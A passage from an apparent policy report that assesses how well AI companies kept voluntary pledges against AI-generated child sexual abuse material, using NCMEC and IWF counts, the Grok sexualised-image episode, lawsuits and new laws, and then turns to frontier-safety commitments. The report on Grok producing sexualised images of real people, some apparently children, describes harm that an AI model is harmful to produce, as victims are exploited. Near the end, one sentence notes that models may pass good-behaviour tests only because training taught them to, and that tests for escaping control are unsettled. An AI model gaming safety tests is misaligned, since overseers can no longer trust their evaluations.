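In her letter to NCMEC, Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". The form's technical documentation says a company should tick the box if it believes the file contains AI-generated content. Companies also ticked it for real photographs in training data, for text requests that produced no image, and for known CSAM that a user had uploaded to a chatbot. A company can explain what it means in a free-text field, but is unlikely to do so in hundreds of thousands of automated reports. Pfefferkorn and a colleague had discussed the ambiguity with NCMEC in February 2025, five months before the Times article.

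NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise the system and allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even with a better form, the information collected would depend on what they chose to enter.

That is a fair defence of the form, but it doesn't explain why NCMEC published the total without a warning. NCMEC knew that the box had several meanings and that one company had sent most of the reports. Pfefferkorn calculated that Amazon AI Services' reports had risen from an average of 84 a day to over 2,000. NCMEC could have published the total with and without Amazon in September 2025, as it did the following March.

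Pfefferkorn went too far in the other direction when she concluded that there "never was a massive increase" in AIG-CSAM, because the number of reports doesn't show whether it increased a lot, a little or not at all. Excluding Amazon's, there were still between 60,000 and 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, depending on whose total one uses, or roughly 9 to 15 times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI sent most of these, and better detection could account for much of the increase in reports.

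### What the IWF counted

The IWF's figures are closer to what most people have in mind, because they include only material realistic enough to be illegal under the relevant British law. But the trend depends heavily on the unit:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down 34% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up about 265-fold |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
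| Webpages, January to June only | 42 | 210 | up 400% |

The 2025 totals come from IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), and the webpage counts come from IWF (2025). The 2024 totals were calculated by subtracting the 2025 figures from those for the two years combined (15,036 items) in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

In 2025, the first full calendar year after the pledge, still images fell by a third while videos rose. The most likely explanation is that video generators had become much better and some offenders had switched to them. If so, neither the fall in images, which a signatory could present as a success, nor the rise in videos, which a critic could cite in reply, is much evidence of whether companies kept the pledge.

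On 5 October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) and *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*, from the Belgian broadcaster BRF, both give the numbers as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher 2025 figure of 4,586, but the difference is too small to matter.

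The increase is real, but comparing early 2026 with 2025 exaggerates it, because 2025 was a low year for still images. In early 2026, the IWF found still images at 2.8 times the average rate of 2025, but only 1.8 times the rate of 2024. The new figures also leave out videos, so they do not show whether the video trend, the most dramatic of 2025, continued.

The IWF's findings depend on where its analysts search, what people report to them, and whether the analysts can recognise AI-generated material. *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (Desmarais, 2026) says this material is becoming harder to recognise. If an AI-generated image passes for a photograph, the IWF will count it as ordinary CSAM, so the AI count could fall simply because the generators had improved.

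Hotlines in other countries can't easily fill the gap, because they count different things. INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), from the international network of hotlines, reports that some members have seen a 2,000 per cent rise in "virtual content" since 2023. That category includes animation, and some of it is legal.

### Why a sound count would not settle the question

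The Thorn pledge asks companies to look harder, which leads to more reports. Child sex trafficking shows how large this effect can be. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of it in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and says it is starting to get a more realistic picture of the problem. If the pledge had the same effect on AIG-CSAM, the problem would seem to be getting worse even though the pledge was working.

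Even a complete count of AI-generated abuse images, including unreported ones, would not show whether the pledge worked, because much of the material comes from open-weight models or from companies that never signed it.

Suppose offenders make 10,000 images in one year, 2,000 of them with signatories' products. The pledge then cuts that 2,000 to 1,000, but the other 8,000 doubles to 16,000 because open models have improved. The total rises by 70 per cent, to 17,000, even though the pledge worked as intended. Without the pledge, the number made with signatories' products might also have doubled, to 4,000, so the pledge may have prevented 3,000 images.

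The example assumes that people give up when a signatory blocks them. If all 3,000 images came from people who then moved to an open model, the pledge made the signatories' products safer without reducing the number of images. Probably some people give up and others switch, since running a model at home takes more effort than typing into a website, but neither NCMEC's figures nor the IWF's can show how many do each.

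Nobody can observe what the signatories would have done without the pledge. Several already had filters in April 2024, and all of them had other reasons to add more, including criminal law and the fear of scandal. It would also be hard to tell whether the pledge had caused any fall in the numbers. The signatories could claim credit for a fall even if it happened because police had closed a few large forums or a new law had frightened offenders.

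### Measures that would serve better

**Failure rates on a fixed test** would show whether a signatory's products had become safer. A tester with legal permission would send the same requests to each new version of a product and publish the share that produced abusive material. Unlike a count of blocked prompts, this rate does not rise just because more offenders try to make such material. The requests must stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to refuse those and little else. The tester should also replace some requests regularly, running both the old and new sets on the same product version at each change so that results stay comparable.

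A tester would need about 2,300 requests for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Google says it evaluated far more responses than that in 2024.

**Splitting reports by type** would have prevented the confusion over Amazon. NCMEC's form could have one field for whether the file is AI-generated, AI-altered, unaltered or unknown, and another for whether the company found it in training data, a user's upload or a model's output. Amazon would then have reported its genuine finds as unaltered files from training data. Childlight proposes a similar division into wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic elements.

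A better form will not help if companies leave it blank. Companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated since October 2023. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's own staff had labelled more than 158,000. Google's automatic tagging should help. NCMEC could encourage other companies to answer the question by publishing how often each one leaves it blank. It already names companies whose reports mostly fail to show where an offence took place. Its 2025 list included Invoke and Amazon AI Services, though NCMEC says Amazon has since improved.

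**The source model, where known,** would show whether an image came from a company that had made a pledge. A company knows the source when it reports something its own product made, and a watermark can sometimes identify an image found elsewhere. Many images will have no identifiable source. The known cases will also overrepresent companies that mark and report their output, so a careful signatory could appear responsible for far more abuse than the developer of an open model whose images carry no mark. It would be safer to track each company's numbers over time than to rank companies, and to publish the share of images with no known source alongside those numbers.

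**Surveys of victims** would depend least on what companies choose to detect. Researchers could ask a random sample of teenagers every year whether anyone had used AI to make a sexual image of them. The closest existing source is Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s ask the IWF and the helpline Childline to get sexual images of themselves taken down. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), children sent 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that included images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF judged that 268 of the 420 contained illegal material, compared with 221 of the 397.

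This evidence is worrying because it comes from the children themselves. But the service has only let them mark an image as fake since 2025, so part of the rise may come from more children noticing the option. The reports also leave out children who never ask for help, whom a random survey would include.

A survey would miss very young children and victims who don't know that an image of them exists. It would also have to be large. If 2 per cent of teenagers had been victims, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them, and the margin of error would be nearly a percentage point either way. With 20,000 teenagers, the margin would shrink to about 0.2 points, small enough to detect whether the problem had grown or shrunk by a quarter. The survey could also ask victims which app or website was used, since they may well know if a classmate made the image.

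## Compare signatories with non-signatories, and pledges with laws

National totals cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies do, but comparing signatories with non-signatories might. The obvious non-signatory to look at is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the winter of 2025–26, its chatbot Grok produced a huge number of sexualised pictures of real people, some of whom appeared to be children. No signatory has had a public failure of that size in one of its own products, but the pledge is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

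### How many images Grok made

Grok is built into X, the social network Musk also owns. X opened Grok's image generation to all its users in December 2025, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph someone else posted, and Grok would publish the result in reply. Many people asked it to undress the person in the picture.

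The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Grok generated about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to a summary of the estimate by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm now suing xAI. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted, classified them with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up the result. The figure for children was extrapolated from 101 images in the sample.

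CCDH's estimate of 23,000 is based on 101 images, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as sexualised and how old a person in a generated picture looks. CCDH counted people in bikinis and underwear as well as more explicit images, so its 23,000 is not a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 CSAM, which the evidence does not support. Many may be CSEM instead, but the Thorn pledge covers both.

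CCDH is also a long-standing critic of X, which sued it in 2023 and lost in the trial court. Two other estimates suggest that CCDH got the scale about right. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Bloomberg reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on Grok's account over 24 hours.

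| Estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | 11 days | About 3 million, of anyone | About 270,000 |
| New York Times | 9 days | At least 1.8 million, of women | At least 200,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours | About 6,700 an hour | About 160,000 |

European Newsroom, citing CNN, gave "at least 6,700" for 5 and 6 January together. That looks like Oh's hourly figure with "an hour" left out. As a two-day total, it would be far too low to fit the other two estimates.

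The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) came closest to a legal finding. In January 2026 it said its analysts had found imagery of girls that was criminal under British law on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made it with Grok. The IWF could judge whether the images were illegal, but it had to rely on the users' word that Grok had made them.

### How xAI responded

Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH counted sexualised images, not only naked ones, so his statement doesn't contradict its count. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation.

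xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, and only paying subscribers could then generate images on X. A week later X announced measures to stop people editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* The changes did not cover people who used Grok's built-in assistant, as Politico found and BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) repeated.

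Reuters then tested the new limits with photographs of its own adult reporters. In early February it reported that Grok had produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 first-round attempts, often after being told that the person had not consented. xAI replied with a stock phrase, "Legacy Media Lies". By July, the free version of Grok returned an error when the US broadcaster NPR tried a similar request, according to NPR's story *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), published by Michigan Public. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned the Reuters finding without giving its date, so a reader might think Reuters had tested Grok that autumn.

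On 14 July xAI sued one of its users, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service and defeated Grok's safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind. Users who make abuse images are responsible for them, but the Thorn principles rest on the assumption that developers are responsible too, since their purpose is to make misuse difficult.

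xAI did not sign and made no promise to guard its products, so the right entry for it in a table of verdicts is "not applicable". If it had signed, the verdict on that promise would have been "not kept" as of January 2026, because a safeguard that lets through images on this scale fails at its basic purpose. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle.

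### What the regulators have decided

No regulator had published a decision on Grok's images in the two main European cases by early December 2026, eleven months after the episode.

Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The case does not cover xAI, because Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert timeline, 2026). The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, and many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the Act (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

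On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It had not yet issued a provisional finding, which has to come before any fine. It discovered that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. Ofcom says that problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

The European Commission opened its case against X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". X's reports have the same weakness as the companies' answers to Thorn, because the company chose what to include, but the Commission can punish X for a bad report.

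Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster and temporarily blocked Grok in January. California's attorney general and the UK's data protection regulator also opened investigations. xAI and X made their main changes within two weeks of New Year, long before any ruling could force them to, so they were evidently responding to the threat of action and bad publicity.

### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

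The most direct comparison between a signatory and a non-signatory may come from a US court. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee sued xAI in federal court in California on 16 March 2026. They say in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that a man used real photographs of them as minors to generate CSAM, and they seek to represent everyone in the United States harmed in the same way. On 14 July two more plaintiffs joined, and the suit added Stability AI as a defendant.

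These are the main allegations, none of which a court has tested:

- **Against xAI:** it designed and marketed Grok to produce sexual content, left out safeguards that are standard in the industry, and licensed the model to other apps that produced CSAM. It also sent poor reports to NCMEC.
- **Against Stability AI:** it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset containing CSAM, released them for anyone to modify, and weakened its safeguards after users complained. Other developers then built nudify apps on its models.

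xAI did not reply to NPR or to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had robust safeguards.

Most of Stability AI's alleged conduct came before it signed the pledge in April 2024. It released the first public version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Version 2, which had a stricter filter on its training data, followed that November, and the next two main releases came in December 2022 and July 2023. So if the plaintiffs prove that Stability AI loosened its filter in the release after version 2, that misconduct would predate the pledge and would not show that the company broke it.

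The pledge becomes relevant if the weakness continued after Stability AI signed in April 2024. NPR reports that the allegation covers the company's "more recent releases", some of which came out after that date. NPR also cites research in which a later model produced sexual content more often than version 2. That supports part of the plaintiffs' account, but the research concerns sexual content in general. A checker should therefore ask which version the perpetrator's app ran, when Stability AI released it, and whether the company still offered that version after signing.

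The plaintiffs also have to explain how both companies were involved. In March they said the man had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone. In their July complaint, they added that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. Both can be true, since an app can use several models, but the court will need evidence of which model made which images.

The allegations about reporting are the most useful for comparing the two groups. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found that police could not act on 90 per cent of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about the user. The complaint alleges that in one plaintiff's case xAI sent NCMEC the original innocent photograph but none of the thousands of images Grok had made from it, and did not answer investigators who asked for the user's IP address. If true, this is a serious failure. But Amazon, a signatory, also sent NCMEC reports in 2025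 that police could not act on, though those concerned pictures from the web, not its own users. The list of signatories therefore did not show which company was sending usable reports.

Two procedural rulings that could be mistaken for part of this case came in a separate suit, which a different group filed against xAI in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes, mostly of adults. Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026) lists that suit under a different case number. The judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, as Kim (2026) reported on 30 July in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. On 28 September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, which appears to be the ruling in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, makes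 the allegation, also unproven, that xAI trained Grok on abusive images that Grok itself had produced.

### Why the contrast says little about the pledge

Companies chose whether to sign, and those that already had safeguards had less to lose by signing. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's new ban, made a similar point about the law. She said most AI providers "already have measures in place", so complying would be a small burden for them, according to *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* in Tech Policy Press.

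This kind of selection can make a pledge look very effective even if it does nothing. Suppose there are ten careful AI companies and ten careless ones, and nine of the careful companies and two of the careless ones sign. Each careful company has a 90 per cent chance of having good safeguards and each careless one has a 20 per cent chance, whether or not it signs. On average, 77 per cent of the eleven signatories will have good safeguards, compared with 28 per cent of the nine non-signatories.

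xAI may also never have refused. Thorn's working group began in July 2023, the month Musk announced xAI, and xAI had no image generator when the first companies signed. It could have joined later, as Invoke did, but its absence from the original list tells us little about its attitude.

The difference between signatories and non-signatories is smaller than the Grok episode suggests. NPR reports that Google and OpenAI, both signatories, also released image tool updates in 2025 that let users strip people down to bikinis. When NPR tested the tools in July 2026, both refused to do this. Neither company built its tool into a social network that published the results automatically, so xAI's product decisions probably explain much of the difference in scale. The signatories also include Civitai, which knowingly left risky models available for download.

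A signature could be a useful signal about a company even if signing didn't change what the company did, but for this pledge it is a weak one. It is better to compare each company with itself before and after it signed. Civitai's three improvements, which matched items on Thorn's list, are better evidence for the pledge than anything xAI did or failed to do.

### Other companies that did not sign

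Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, did not sign, but it reports in its model card for FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) that it filtered sexual content from its training data, worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM at a later stage of training, and had outsiders test the model before release. Nobody has confirmed these claims, so the verdict would be "cannot be told", as it is for most of the signatories' claims. They are still more specific than the one-sentence answer about training data that OpenAI, a signatory, gave Thorn.

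Black Forest Labs supplied image generation from August 2024 to xAI, which had not signed the pledge, and from that November to Mistral AI, which had. Mistral AI admitted to Thorn that, despite its pledge, it had not found out what Black Forest Labs did about abuse. A pledge that binds only the company whose name is on the product can leave out the company that made the model.

Hugging Face, which also did not sign, changed its terms in November 2025 to require people who upload models to take steps to prevent their misuse for child sexual exploitation. Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced the change and said it followed her office's warnings. The Thorn pledge had included a similar voluntary commitment since 2024, but in Australia Hugging Face faced a fine.

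### What the law now requires

Several governments have made binding rules about the same harm since the companies signed.

| Law | Duty | Maximum penalty | In force | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: Take It Down Act | Do not publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Prison for publishers: 2 years, or 3 if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms | 19 May 2025 for publishers, 19 May 2026 for platforms | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission for platforms |
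| California: AB 621 | Do not make sexual deepfakes without consent or knowingly help a service that does | Damages of $50,000, or $250,000 if malicious | 1 January 2026 | Victims and public prosecutors can sue |
| UK: Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Do not make, possess or supply AI tools made to produce CSAM | 5 years in prison | Passed in April 2026; this offence had not started in August | None possible until it starts |
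| EU: AI Act, Article 5 | Do not sell or use AI systems that make CSAM or sexual deepfakes without consent | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 | Requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta |
| Australia: standard for designated internet services | Reduce the risk that AI services and model hosts produce or spread child abuse material | 49.5 million Australian dollars | 22 December 2024 | A nudify company withdrew; Hugging Face changed its terms |

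The US law covers less of the pledge than the other laws do. It punishes people who publish an image and makes platforms respond to complaints, but it doesn't require developers to prevent their models from making the image. Separate federal laws already make CSAM itself a crime.

California's law goes further by covering companies that help nudify services stay in business, such as payment firms and web hosts. If such a company keeps serving a nudify site for 30 days after receiving evidence about it, the law presumes that it is helping knowingly. Older laws can also work. San Francisco's city attorney used them to sue the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten were offline or blocked in California.

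The EU ban comes closest to turning the pledge into law. It covers systems made for abuse and general systems that lack adequate safeguards, so a developer can break the law without intending anyone to misuse its product. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of a safeguard. "Adequate" is vague, and regulators or courts will have to decide how often a model may fail before its safeguards are inadequate.

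A second EU rule began to apply to older systems on the same day. Companies whose generators were on the market before August 2026 must now mark the output as AI-made in a form that software can read, or face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The marks must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", which is nearly the same escape clause as in the Thorn pledge, but a regulator can now disagree with a company about what is feasible.

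Companies do not always obey a law once it is passed. Research for Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still online in the EU on the day the EU ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge a law, but companies had known the ban was coming since May, when Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported the deal.

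The law is especially hard to enforce against small foreign operators. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a parliamentary committee that collecting fines from overseas sites with no British assets can be "particularly challenging". He also explained in his letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that Ofcom cannot get a court to block a site merely because it has not paid. A site can block British visitors, ignore the fine and come back later.

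Australia has the clearest results so far. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British-based company whose nudify sites attracted about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. Two months later the company withdrew the sites from Australia, but they remained available elsewhere. Hugging Face's new terms, however, apply to its users everywhere, so one country's rule can change how a large company acts worldwide.

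### Which promises are still voluntary

Companies that signed the pledge now have to do some of what they promised, though it depends on where they operate.

| What the signatories promised | What these laws require | What is still voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean training data | US online services must report CSAM they know about | Searching for it; separating pictures of children from adult sexual content |
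| Stress-test models | No specific test | Nearly all of it |
| Guard products | Safeguards in the EU and Australia | Most preventive measures under US federal law |
| Mark AI-made content | Machine-readable marks in the EU | Most of it elsewhere |
| Host models responsibly | Duties on model hosts in Australia | Assessing every model before hosting it |
| Remove nudify tools | Bans in the EU; liability for helpers in California | Removing them from search results in most places |
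| Remove abusive content | Removal after notice in the US; wider duties in the UK | Looking for new material in the US |
| Give developers safety information; fund research | Nothing specific | Nearly all of it |
| Publish progress | Answers to eSafety's notices in Australia | Public reports on all nine promises |

The laws mostly apply to finished products and to content that people can see. The pledges about training data, testing and documentation cover earlier stages of a model's development and are the hardest for outsiders to check. An EU regulator investigating inadequate safeguards could ask for a company's test results, but the ban does not require the company to publish them.

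The Commission's requests to Google and Meta may be more useful to a checker than another Thorn survey. Both companies left gaps in their answers to Thorn about nudify tools, and they now have to tell the Commission how they are preventing the tools' spread. If the Commission publishes their answers, a checker could change Google's verdict from "cannot be told" to a definite one.

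## Apply the method to frontier-safety pledges

Eight of the eleven companies that signed the Thorn pledge have also promised governments that they will manage the severe risks of their most capable models, such as help with building weapons. A checker can ask the same five questions about these promises and use the same five verdicts. The questions are often harder to answer because the promises are vaguer and the harms are rarer.

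### What the companies promised

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using outside experts as well as their own staff
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the parameters someone would need to copy a model
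- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and pictures
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- help with problems such as climate change and cancer

These promises cover only some of a company's models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that the July version applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could therefore release a cheaper, weaker model to millions of people and argue that the promises didn't cover it.

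At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included seven companies that had signed the Thorn pledge a month earlier, and xAI, which never signed that pledge. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

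The Seoul promise has a deadline, unlike any of the Thorn promises. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could both keep the promise and accept very different levels of danger.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. They scored all 16 companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside tests. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

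Two of the researchers, who had both studied the promises closely, independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute the disagreements largely to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent and Stability AI scored 37. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

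The averages for the eight commitments are below. The last column is a judgement about how much a checker can infer from a company's silence about its conduct.

| Commitment | Average score | What silence reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | A fair amount, if the company makes images or sound |
| Publish abilities and limits | 64% | A lot, because publishing is the promise |
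| Research risks to society | 55% | Little, because the wording is so vague |
| Share information | 53% | Little, because companies may share it privately |
| Test models | 35% | Little, because companies can test without publishing |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | Some, because companies like to publicise this work |
| Reward reports of flaws | 34% | A lot, because a secret reward attracts nobody |
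| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Little, because secrecy can be part of the protection |

The paper has two averages for model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The headline figure of 17 per cent counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which leaves 10 zeros and raises the average to 23 per cent. The overall average of 53 per cent matches the detailed table. Model weights have the lowest average either way.

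The 92 per cent score for marking AI-generated content is too high. Only eight of the companies made models that produce images or sound. The other eight, including Anthropic, got all four points for a promise that did not apply to them. Marking these indicators "not applicable" for those companies instead lowers the average overall score from 53 to just under 50 per cent, and Anthropic's from 80 to 77.

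### Whether the score measures conduct

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their score, which is that a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero for it. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies never promised to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting.

OpenAI, for example, lost a point because it had not described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its models. It may well have had one, so the right verdict is "cannot be told". If we treat every zero as unknown, Apple kept between 13 and 100 per cent of its promises.

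The points are uncertain too, because they rest on what companies say about themselves. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and NCMEC, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers also chose to exclude outside evidence, so a scandal cannot lower a company's score. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls what it publishes, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether safeguards work.

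The score measures conduct best when companies promised to do something publicly. They promised to publish the safety evaluations they had carried out, but the researchers found published evaluations from only five of the 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pledge lets companies withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish, but that would hardly justify publishing nothing. For most of the other eleven, "not kept as of December 2024" is a reasonable verdict on that part of the promise, unless the company can show that it had released no model within the pledge's scope. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, and a reward could hardly work if outsiders couldn't find out about it.

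The ranking does not show that the pledge improved anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep their commitments, and these reports may have raised its members' scores. But its members also have the most staff to write safety documents, and they might have published as much without promising the White House anything.

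### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

The number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. So probably only about five had one when the year began, seven months after the Seoul summit. The February deadline seems to have helped, but the 12 may include companies that did not sign in Seoul, so the figure does not mean that 12 of the 16 signatories had a framework.

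xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took six. The verdict on its promise to publish would have been "partly kept" in February 2025, and a checker who looked for the first time that autumn would have missed the delay.

Two companies that had published their frameworks early later loosened them:

- In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any such decision.
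- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on.

Each company had a serious argument for its change, since a promise that only the most careful developer keeps may do little good. Neither change clearly breaks the Seoul commitments, which are weak because a company that promises to stay below a threshold it sets can keep its promise by raising the threshold. A checker should therefore save a dated copy of each framework and judge a model by the version in force when the company began developing it.

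The frameworks seem to have influenced some decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Frameworks are meant to lead to decisions like these, although outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what the tests found.

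Safety indexes can combine such information into a grade, but they also rely partly on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited companies to "showcase additional information" about how they manage risk, for expert graders to consider. This is fair to companies whose best work isn't public, but a company may get a better grade for writing better answers. An index should therefore show which points depend on answers that nobody has checked.

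### A narrower promise about elections

A third pledge was narrower and applied only to elections in 2024. Twenty companies signed this accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and seven of them also signed the Thorn pledge two months later. The accord covered convincing AI-generated sound, pictures and video that faked candidates or election officials, or that misled people about when, where and how to vote.

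This is much clearer than "severe risk", and the elections set a fixed deadline. But the accord set no common format for reporting and named nobody to check the results, so anyone checking afterwards whether a company had kept its word faced the same problem as with the Thorn pledge.

### How the three kinds of pledge compare

| Feature | Child safety | Elections | Frontier safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
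| Clarity of definition | High for CSAM, lower for CSEM | Fairly high, though satire is a hard case | Low; companies set their own thresholds |
| Existing detection tools | Hash lists and classifiers | Watermarks and classifiers | Tests of dangerous abilities; no settled test for loss of control |
| Reporting duties | US services must report CSAM they know about | None in the accord | Serious incidents, under newer laws in California and the EU |
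| Legality of outside testing | Often illegal | Mostly legal | Mostly legal |
| Visibility of failure | Often visible, through victims and hotlines | High for fakes that spread widely | Low until something goes badly wrong |
| Cost of keeping the promise | Moderate | Moderate | Potentially very high |

Frontier-safety pledges may be harder to check than pledges on child sexual abuse material, first because it is less clear what would count as keeping them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits too early, because companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests.

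The harms are also too rare to count. If a company's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 97 per cent chance of no catastrophe in three years. If the risk is ten times smaller, that chance is 99.7 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe therefore gives almost no evidence about which company is safer. By contrast, a hotline can find thousands of AIG-CSAM images in a few months.

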